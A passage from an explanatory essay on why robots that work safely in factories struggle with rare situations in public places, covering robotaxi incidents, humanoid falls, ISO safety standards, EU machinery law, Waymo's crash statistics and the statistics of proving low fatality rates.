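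Other crowds and storms have caused similar trouble. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, so a car that stops safely can wait only as long as its power lasts.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) relays a local account of water up to three feet deep in places. These cars blocked streets by stopping, whereas the car in San Antonio had continued when it should have stopped. More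 caution about water makes cars less likely to continue when they should stop but more likely to block streets, unless they also become better at judging depth.

### What a stop costs

When a robotaxi stops in traffic, the car behind may hit it, and an ambulance may be unable to pass. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Stopping is more dangerous on fast roads, because other drivers have less time to react and there may be no shoulder to pull onto. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo suspended its motorway service nationwide in November 2026, after California had banned its cars from freeways over a series of incidents. Keeping the cars off those roads narrows their operational design domain and avoids the need to stop there.

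Stopping is usually much less dangerous for a pavement delivery robot than for a car. A 40-kilogram robot at 6 km/h has about 56 joules of kinetic energy, against some 190,000 for a two-tonne car at 50 km/h. It can stop almost at once, and a passer-by can often push it aside. The objection that a robot need only recognise trouble and stop is therefore most convincing for these robots, but stopping in the wrong place can still put people at risk. A robot that stops on a narrow pavement may leave a wheelchair user no way round except the road, and one that stops halfway over a crossing will be in the path of cars when the lights change. The robot has to recognise such places and leave them before it stops, which again requires working perception.

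A humanoid has to distinguish between standing still and switching off. It keeps its balance by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. If a rigid pole of height L topples from upright, its top reaches the ground at a speed of

√(3gL)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a height of 1.7 metres this is about 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A humanoid whose knees buckle would fall differently and probably more slowly, but 60 or 70 kilograms of machinery could still badly injure a child standing next to it.

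If the trouble is only an unfamiliar object, the humanoid can stand still with its motors on, because balance relies mainly on sensors in its body rather than on recognising its surroundings. If a motor is failing or the battery is nearly empty, it should sit or kneel before its motors lose power. That takes a few seconds and a clear patch of floor, which a robot with faulty perception may be unable to detect. Some tasks rule out both ways of stopping. A humanoid helping a frail person out of bed would leave them half-lifted if it froze and would drop them if it lost power.

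## What a factory controls and a public place does not

Factory engineers choose the robot's task, the room it works in and the people who may come near it, which keeps out many rare cases. They rarely face a robot that cannot stop safely, like the humanoid with a half-lifted patient. They can also protect workers with devices that do not have to recognise anything, so a perception error may spoil a part without hurting anybody.

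### Keeping rare cases out of the room

A factory arm that packs tins of soup works in one spot under constant light. It handles a few known products, and trays hold each tin in the same position. The staff are trained, and visitors need permission to enter. If reflections from a steel panel cause perception errors, a technician can move the panel or paint it matt. Many factory arms need hardly any perception because they repeat programmed movements.

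Removing a few common features from a room greatly reduces the number of rare combinations. In the earlier example of street scenes with 20 possible features, one scene in 63 had at least four of them. If a factory eliminated 15 of the 20, only 32 combinations would be possible instead of about a million, and about one scene in 33,000 would have four or more features.

Repetition helps with the cases that remain. An arm that works day and night at one part every ten seconds handles 8,640 parts a day, so a defect that affects one part in 10,000 turns up about six times a week. Engineers soon have examples to train on. When something new arrives, the arm can usually stop moving or push the item into a reject bin, and the factory loses a tin or a few minutes of work.

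Even a factory never has complete control over the conditions that affect a robot's perception. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) mentions that reflections and dust can disrupt perception in industrial production. But a factory's managers can clean the lens, screen off the dust or take the robot out of service.

### Protection that does not depend on recognition

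The simplest safeguard is a fence with a gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Where materials have to pass through an opening, a light curtain does the same job. It is a row of light beams that stops the robot when anything breaks one, whatever it is. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) warns that optical sensors have difficulty with transparent, black and shiny objects, but that sensors which detect a broken beam work even with very shiny ones.

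A safety-rated laser scanner scans the area around a robot and stops the robot when something enters a chosen zone. "Safety-rated" means engineers have shown, by an established method, that the device very rarely fails in a dangerous way. Some robot arms work without a fence because their makers limit how hard the arms can hit or squeeze a person.

ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, covers all of these safeguards. Its second part deals with whole robot cells, including their layout, perimeter guarding and minimum separation distances, according to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*. The current edition, from February 2025, replaced one from 2011. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the old one required just a few.

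IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* describes several of these functions, including a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. For robot arms that may touch people, the standard limits force and pressure, and it distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and pushing aside their arm or shoulder. The default reliability for a protective stop is "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

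Engineers can calculate such rates because the devices only have to distinguish a few simple states. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) quotes figures for a Siemens emergency stop. The button and the controller that reads it have a combined rate of about 5.9 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 170 million hours. The button is either pressed or not, so the failure rate depends on how fast the components wear out. A learned detector of people has no comparable rate, because how often it fails depends on the people and scenes in front of it, and nobody knows their distribution in a public place.

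These safeguards have a drawback, since a scanner also stops the robot for a dropped cardboard box. A factory can accept such stops because the zone around the robot is normally empty.

### How far away a person has to be

A robot may also share an open space with workers if it slows down as they approach and stops before they can reach it. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. It depends on the protective separation distance, the smallest gap the standard allows between a person and any dangerous moving part. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

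S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped.
- S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake.
- S_s is its braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 moved the formula into a normative annex, which companies must follow to claim compliance with the standard.

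*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2.0 metres per second squared, so it needs another 0.5 seconds to stop.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the person | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
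| Movement of the robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Braking distance | 1.0² / (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | Given | 0.33 m |
| Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.90 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's own movement. The formula assumes that people keep walking straight at the robot, so it does not require predicting what they will do.

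In industry the usual method is a light curtain that stops the robot once someone crosses it, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). A laser scanner allows a gentler response. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, the robot stops if a person comes closer than a distance d₀ and runs at full speed if everyone is beyond a larger distance d₁. In between, its share of full speed is

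s(d) = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

where d is the distance to the nearest person. With d₀ at 1.9 metres and d₁ at 3.9, a person 2.9 metres away would slow the robot to half speed.

The calculation is only as accurate as its inputs, and *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* lists heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors among the things that change them. If worn brakes halved the robot's deceleration, the required distance would rise from 1.90 to 2.95 metres. A factory can inspect the brakes and sweep the floor. It can also forbid running, which matters because ISO 13855, the related standard that gives approach speeds, explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2010). The 2024 edition still uses 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2.0 for a reaching hand, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*.

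### Deaths behind the fence

Factory robots have killed people. In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, seized a man and crushed him to death against a conveyor belt. *South Korea robot crushes man to death* (Sarkar, 2023) reported that the robot had confused him with a box of vegetables. If so, the death was a clear perception failure in a controlled setting, which would seriously weaken the contrast between factories and public places.

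The Star's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (2023), an Associated Press story, gives a different account. The man worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Security video indicated that he had moved near the robot carrying a box, which probably set it off. A police official said the robot had clearly not confused a human with a box, because it was not sophisticated enough. In this version, its sensors correctly detected a box, but the robot had no way to take into account that a man was holding it.

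The same story mentions two other South Korean accidents. A robot seriously injured a worker who was examining it at a car-parts factory in March 2023, and another killed a worker at a milk factory in 2022. At least two of the three victims were inspecting a robot. Three accidents are too few to give a rate, but they fit a known weakness of fences, which can't protect someone who has to work inside them.

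Maintenance workers depend on other safeguards. They can lock the power off or, if the robot has to move while they watch, run it at reduced speed and hold an enabling switch that stops it when they let go. The police initially thought human error was a more likely cause of the Goseong death than a fault in the machine. Even if they were right, a safeguard that people must remember to use is weaker than a fence. The deaths show that factory protection can fail when someone is near a live machine, but they are not evidence that factory robots often fail to recognise rare things.

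### Warehouses and hospitals

A warehouse keeps the public out and trains its staff, but people and vehicles share the aisles. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift with an AI system meant to brake in an emergency. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the system does not recognise a person, and the brake never engages. Here the company has put recognition back into the safety function, even though the public is kept out. A scanner that stopped the forklift for any obstacle would be less prone to this error, but it too would fail if the worker stepped out within the forklift's stopping distance.

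A hospital controls its lighting, its floors and the training of its staff. It can send a delivery robot through service corridors at night. But it can't train its patients or choose its visitors, and some of them will be confused, unsteady or very young. The robot therefore loses most of a factory's protections when it leaves a service corridor for one that patients and visitors use.

The second part of ISO 10218 makes a similar distinction. It excludes healthcare, service robots and consumer products, along with hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). The relevant difference is who can come near the robot and how much its operator can change, rather than the type of building.

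### What a public place takes away

| What changes in public | Factory protection that is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | Training and working procedures | A shopper steps behind a reversing robot |
| Children | Restricted entry and an assumed walking speed | A child runs at the robot or crouches beside it |
| Crowds | An empty zone around the robot | People pass within half a metre |
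| Animals | Fences and closed doors | A dog's lead stretches across the robot's path |
| Clothing | Rules on work clothes | A long coat hides someone's legs |
| Weather | A roof and constant light | Rain covers the lens, or ice lengthens the braking distance |
| Deliberate interference | Entry control and supervision | Someone tapes over a camera |
| Surroundings that belong to others | Authority to change the room | A glass door stays unmarked |

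Some of these changes add rare cases, while others remove the safeguards that made rare cases harmless. The separation formula shows how hard it is to keep a safe distance in a crowd. A pavement delivery robot travelling at 6 km/h, with the same reaction time, brakes and measurement errors as in the worked example, would need to stay 3.0 metres from anyone walking towards it, which is more than the width of many pavements. At 250 millimetres per second it would still need 0.92 metres. Even a robot that barely moved would need 0.65 metres, because a person covers 0.32 metres while the robot reacts and the allowances add 0.33.

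A child running at 4 metres per second would raise the distance in the original example from 1.90 to 3.58 metres. A robot that kept to such distances on a busy pavement would hardly ever move. It has to pass people at close range, which is acceptable only if a collision would do little harm or if the robot can predict where each person is going. Prediction needs perception, so outside the empty zone the robot again faces the recognition problem that the zone had let it avoid.

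### Perception failures and control failures

There is little evidence about robots other than cars, and much of it consists of videos that do not show why something went wrong. In one widely shared video, from West Hollywood in September 2025, a food delivery robot moves in front of a man on a mobility scooter and stops, and the two collide. The robot may have failed to detect the scooter, detected it but misjudged its path, or stopped because of a rule to stop near people. The video is consistent with all three explanations, but only the first is a failure to detect something rare.

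Another video from 2025 shows a Unitree H1 humanoid thrashing while it hangs from a support. Its operators said they had run its full-body control software while its feet were off the ground. This was a failure of control rather than recognition, so more training pictures of unusual objects would not have prevented it. We can't calculate a failure rate from either video without also counting the similar encounters that ended well.

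Trials in homes raise a different difficulty, because a person may be steering the robot. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO home humanoid in October 2025, it planned for human operators to guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. Success at a guided chore is evidence about the hardware and the operator, but it is little evidence about the robot's own perception. A useful published rate would separate guided chores from those the robot does on its own, and would count missed people or objects per encounter.

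Ding and colleagues at Siemens set up a work cell for a humanoid robot that separates perception from control almost completely. A Unitree G1 walked between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space, picking up and putting down one-inch cubes. A conveyor enclosed most of the space, and a light curtain guarded the open side. When something broke the curtain, a safety controller sent a stop command by radio to software on the robot, which told the balance controller to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot also stood still if the radio connection failed.

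No part of this stop depends on recognising a person. Ding and colleagues even left the robot's own lidar-based obstacle stop out of their safety argument, because nobody had established how reliable it was. They could apply the standard calculations up to the point where the command left the controller, but not to the robot's response. A conventional machine becomes safe when a switch cuts its power, and the reliability of the switch is known. A humanoid relies on its balance software instead, and there is no accepted method yet for calculating that software's dangerous failure rate.

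So perfect perception would not make a humanoid safe in public, and some of its accidents will not be evidence for the argument about rare cases. Perception and control failures can also combine. A robot that detects a toy on the floor too late may lose its balance while trying to avoid it, and the fall would look like a control failure.

Researchers have studied some of these problems more than others. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, while fewer dealt with software security or standards.

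### Restoring some control

A company that puts robots in public places can recover part of what a factory has, but each measure makes the robot less useful.

| Measure | What it partly restores | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow operational design domain | Constant conditions | Fewer hours of service and fewer customers |
| Low speed | Time to stop | A 1 km delivery takes 10 minutes at 6 km/h but 67 minutes at 250 mm/s |
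| Low mass | Limits on force | The robot can't carry heavy loads or support a person |
| Mapped routes | A fixed layout | Surveys, updates and cancelled trips when a route changes |
| Staff nearby | Trained supervision | Wages, which may cancel the saving |
| Changes to the place | Authority over the room | Permission, building work and lost floor space |

Narrowing the domain a little may achieve less than expected. In the example with 20 features, suppose a delivery company stops service in rain, in darkness and when the sun is low, which removes three features. Scenes with at least four features would fall from one in 63 to one in 114. The company would lose a good part of its working hours and remove slightly less than half of the rare combinations, whereas the factory removed nearly all of them. Avoiding these conditions may still be worthwhile for other reasons, since rain also affects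 sensors and brakes directly.

Low speed and low mass protect people without depending on what the robot recognises, which makes them the closest substitute for a fence. They suit a robot that carries a sandwich, but not one that has to lift a wardrobe or a patient. Even a light, slow robot can trip someone who doesn't notice it.

Changing the place works best where one owner controls it. A restaurant can widen the aisles for a serving robot if it gives up a few tables, and its waiters can step in when the robot gets stuck. A family can mark its glass doors and shut the dog in another room, but may soon tire of doing so. The operator of a pavement robot can change little about the pavement.

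The organiser of a public event can approximate a factory cell by keeping visitors behind a temporary barrier. If a 1.7-metre humanoid could walk towards the audience at 1.5 metres per second for two seconds before someone stopped it, and then fall forwards, the barrier would have to stand about 4.7 metres from the robot. Visitors would be safe behind it but could not shake the robot's hand, which may have been the reason for hiring it.

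A narrow domain also makes testing more informative. In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, which assesses industrial safety, describes importance sampling, in which testers run dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then correct the results for the difference. If one kind of awkward crossing occurs on one trip in 100,000, testers could include it in one simulated trip in ten and count each failure there as a ten-thousandth of a failure. They would learn far more from the same number of trips. DNV acknowledges that the result depends on the simulator and on the assumed operating conditions. A factory can hold those conditions steady for years, but on a street the assumed rate of one in 100,000 may be wrong within a year.

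### What the safety standards cover

ISO 13482, which dates from 2014, is the international standard for service robots, the category that includes most robots in shops and homes. By June 2026, a final draft of a new edition was awaiting approval. It covers personal and commercial robots and the conditions under which they may touch people. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for service robots in road traffic, so a delivery robot could meet every clause without having its behaviour at a crossing tested.

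The gap is wider for humanoids. BSI explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482 does not apply in industry. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for robots that would become unstable without power. It was at the committee-draft stage in June 2026. Novanta, which takes part in the work, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so it would finish around mid-2028.

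Even then, the ISO draft would not apply in a shopping centre, because it covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. For other settings it refers to standards such as ISO 13482. A separate working draft, ISO 25874, is to contain requirements common to both kinds of setting. In that draft, ISO notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots, which factory standards do not have to account for.

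周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that humanoids are rapidly entering home companionship, elderly care and childcare. On 2 December 2026 China's industry ministry announced a week of consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoids and others on mechanical and electrical safety. These are proposals to write standards, so they do not yet require anything of manufacturers.

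The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is already law and will apply from 20 January 2027. Under it, autonomous mobile machinery must either work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around it, or carry devices that detect any person, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. It must do both where the risk assessment calls for it. A pavement robot can't work in an enclosed zone, so its safety has to depend on detecting these obstacles, though the law does not require it to identify them.

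Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function. A remote supervisor may start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but only if they can see it and its working area. The machine must not run while this function is off. This role is narrower than in robotaxi companies, which give their cars advice remotely. Robotaxis approved as motor vehicles fall outside the regulation. Some household appliances do too, so whether it applies to a home robot may depend on how the robot is classified.

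The regulation is stricter for safety components that learn. According to the European Parliament's summary, an outside body must assess machine-learning components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this includes a network whose parameters stay fixed after sale. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also keep to a defined task and movement space, a rule that is easier to apply in a factory cell than in a city.

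A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the EU's AI Act applies to such machines. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI will instead apply to machinery through the Machinery Regulation, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into it. Ståhl and Romani object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years, since voluntary standards can't make up for protections that the law does not guarantee. But EUROGIP says the regulation's general safety requirements still apply in full.

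Those general requirements cover the conditions a manufacturer foresees and "foreseeable abnormal situations". A careful engineer can list nearly all of these for a closed cell. On a pavement, the engineer can foresee that something unusual will cross the robot's path, but not everything it might be.

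## How a robot can be safe on average and still fail in rare cases

Waymo's cars have driven in public for years without a human driver, and they crash much less often than people do. That record is a serious objection to the whole argument, because if rare cases were frequent enough to matter and the cars handled them badly, the effect should be visible in the crash figures.

### Waymo's crash record

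By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
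| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injury crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injury crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Motorcycle injury crash | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64–92% |
| Injury crash between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury crash, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

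The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's count but not the uncertainty in the human figure.

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes for Waymo's cars would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably understate the human rate a little.

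Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, published this method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the cars had driven 56.7 million miles. Waymo's summary of the paper reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82% fewer with cyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The figures have changed little since then, though the distance has almost quintupled, so early luck can't explain them.

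### An independent count

In *Rise of the machines*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, read the written account of every crash that companies had reported to the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This removed the scrapes and bumps that companies must report but ordinary drivers don't, and left 64 crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles.

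Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles about a tenth as often as human drivers did. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 crashes, and in 28 of them it was standing still.

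The study is too small to show whether Waymo's cars have the less common types of crashes more or less often than human drivers. The cars had three crashes with cyclists, which is 1.19 times the human rate, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69. They had one crash with a pedestrian, and the interval for that ratio runs from 0.03 to 1.69. The comparison also pools cities with very different results: Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

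In San Francisco, the comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not correct for unreported crashes, while Waymo's covers the streets its cars use, which are denser and riskier. A fair baseline is probably closer to Waymo's figure, but a fivefold gap between two careful estimates is a good reason to treat all of these percentages as approximate. By the IIHS method, Waymo's cars still have an injury crash rate about 75% lower than that of human drivers.

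Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they contain nobody to injure. Nearly half of the crashes in the IIHS sample involved a Waymo car with no occupants, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles the company now drives in California carry no passenger. If that share held everywhere, counting only miles with a passenger would roughly double Waymo's injury rate, to 1.3 per million miles, which is still about a third of the human rate. Waymo also points out that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injuries.

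On surface streets in a few American cities, without snow, Waymo's driverless cars have injured far fewer people per mile than human drivers have. This result reflects the whole service, including remote assistance and limits on where and in what conditions the cars drive, so it does not measure the safety of perception alone. It also applies only to Waymo, since no other company publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

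### What an average leaves open

An average mixes ordinary and rare situations, and a large gain in the ordinary ones can outweigh a large loss in the rest. Suppose that 1% of the injury crashes human drivers have occur in unusual scenes. A robotaxi with 90% fewer crashes than people in ordinary scenes, and ten times as many in unusual ones, would have this share of the human total:

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.199

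Overall, it would have 80% fewer crashes, close to Waymo's real figure. I know of no evidence that Waymo's cars are ten times worse in unusual scenes, but the overall figure doesn't rule it out.

 

The same data do put a likely upper limit on the harm from all causes combined. With three serious crashes in 271 million miles, the true rate is unlikely to be above one per 31 million miles. That limit includes serious injuries from all rare cases, and it holds as long as the cars keep driving in the same kinds of places with software at least as good.

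It is harder to set an upper limit on how often a kind of accident happens when it has never happened before. If it occurred once in 90 million miles on average, a fleet would still have a 5% chance of driving 271 million miles without one. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, a fleet would have one about every five months.

### Proving a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that even a very large fleet takes years to measure them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out the distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If each mile carries the same small probability F of a death, independently of the others, the chance of driving n miles without one is

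(1 − F)^n ≈ exp(−Fn)

To be 95% confident that a fleet is safer than people, this chance has to be no more than 5% for a fleet that is only as safe as people. That gives

n = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the minimum test distance, n, is about 275 million miles if nobody dies during the test. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million.

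Waymo must have passed 275 million miles in early July 2026. Its total was 220.6 million at the end of March (the sum of the city figures Waymo gave then) and 271.3 million at the end of June, an increase of about 3.9 million a week. At that pace it would have reached roughly 360 million by early December. But passing the mark proves nothing unless there were few enough deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately. Its three crashes with "serious injury or worse" may include some. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

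The national death rate is also a poor match for city streets. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles driven on surface streets around Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national figure partly because a crash between two cars counts twice, which is the right way to count for comparison with a single fleet. At that rate, a fleet would need only 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show a lower rate than human drivers. Human drivers would have had about six in Waymo's 271 million miles, so Waymo could show a lower rate with one fatal crash but not quite with two.

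Showing that a fleet's death rate is lower than the human rate is much easier than measuring it. Measuring a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the national rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 42 years at 4 million miles a week. The software will have changed many times by then. A version that runs for three months covers about 52 million miles, far too few to prove anything about deaths.

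### When one event outweighs a thousand

Average harm per crash is harder to estimate than the number of crashes, because a rare severe crash can change the average a lot. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 crashes cause one unit of harm each and the remaining one causes 1,000 units. The true average is about 2. After 500 crashes, 61% of fleets will have had no severe crash, and their operators will calculate an average of 1. The operator of a fleet with exactly one severe crash will calculate an average of 3. No operator will get an answer close to 2, and most will underestimate the average harm by half.

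More data fixes this, but slowly if the tail of harm is heavy. For a Pareto distribution with α between 1 and 2, the typical error of the average after n crashes shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 − 1/α))

The unseen mass of a Zipf distribution shrinks at the same rate, with β in place of α. Halving the error takes 4 times as many crashes with a light tail, 8 times as many if α is 1.5, and 64 times as many if α is 1.2.

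The harm from a single car crash probably does not have such a tail, since a car holds only a few people and seldom hits a crowd. The more plausible source is an event that affects many cars at once, such as a faulty update that reaches 4,000 vehicles overnight. Years of separate, minor crashes would not show how much harm such an event could do. Waymo's headline figures would also capture only part of that harm, because they count crashes by their worst injury. A crash that kills five people and one that breaks someone's leg each add one to the "serious injury or worse" column.

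### More miles or worse driving

A growing fleet produces more incidents even if its driving does not change. If a car encounters an event once per 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week encounters it every two and a half weeks, and a fleet a fifth of that size encounters it every twelve and a half weeks. The risk per mile and the risk to a passenger on any given trip are the same in both fleets, but people in the city read about the event five times as often with the larger fleet.

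This is roughly what happened to Waymo in 2026. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), a New York Times story, describes cars repeatedly encountering situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads to 15 American cities. Small (2026), in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, reports that the fleet had quintupled, and that at least two cars in San Francisco drove over exploding fireworks on 4 July, with one of the cars catching fire. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but that crashes per mile fell and most were minor. Growth therefore accounts for the increase in ordinary crashes.

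Unusual failures are harder to judge because the counts are small. If a fleet has seven incidents of some kind over two periods of equal mileage, and nothing changes between the periods, at least five of the seven will fall in the second period 23% of the time. A rise from two incidents to five is therefore only weak evidence that the fleet's driving has got worse.

Growth also changes where the cars drive. Waymo recalled vehicles in June 2026 because they might enter freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight further incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off by cones. A fleet does not grow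 enough in a week to explain that. More likely, the cars handled some freeway layouts badly and the update did not fix the problem. These incidents don't contradict Waymo's safety figures, which exclude freeways, but they show that the figures are a poor guide to safety on a new kind of road.

Waymo and its regulator disagree about whether such incidents are rare. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about cars that had driven into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", the letter states. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that Morrison gave companies until the end of the month to explain what they would do. A fleet of 4,000 cars may encounter emergency scenes every day even if they are rare per mile. The daily count matters more to a regulator, because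 the effect on fire crews depends on how often they encounter the fleet's cars, not on the rate per mile.

### Looking for rare failures in simulation

Waiting for failures on the road is slow, so engineers try to provoke them in a simulator. Simulating random trips does not help much. If a car fails on one trip in a million, estimating that rate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and therefore about 100 million simulated trips.

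Importance sampling, the method that DNV describes, can need far fewer trips. Testers draw each situation x with probability q(x), which for dangerous situations is higher than the real probability p(x), and then calculate

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the trips that failed

The estimate is right on average if q gives some chance to every situation that can cause a failure, but it is unreliable if q gives too little chance to one of them. Suppose that 60% of the true failures involve pedestrians and 40% involve fallen ladders, and that the testers concentrate on pedestrians. Nearly every set of trips will then contain no ladders, so the estimate will be 40% too low and its error bars will be misleadingly narrow.

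Adaptive search lets the simulator find the dangerous situations. In one version, known as splitting, engineers proceed as follows.

1. They simulate several thousand ordinary trips and measure how close each came to a crash.
2. They keep the closest tenth and make many slightly altered copies of them.
3. They run the copies, keep the closest tenth again, and repeat.

Each round reaches events about ten times as rare as the round before, so six rounds reach one in a million. In the ideal case, an error of 10% takes about 5,400 trips a round, or about 32,000 in total instead of 100 million, which is about 3,000 times faster. The speed-up is smaller when the altered copies are too similar to one another.

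Feng and colleagues went further in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) by training a program to control the surrounding traffic and find the manoeuvres most likely to make the tested car crash. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for results. The program would ordinarily learn very slowly because most moments of a drive involve almost no danger, so they deleted the uneventful moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones. They then tested a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks and estimated its crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would have allowed. At that rate, 2,750 to 275,000 miles of testing would provide as much evidence as 275 million miles of ordinary driving.

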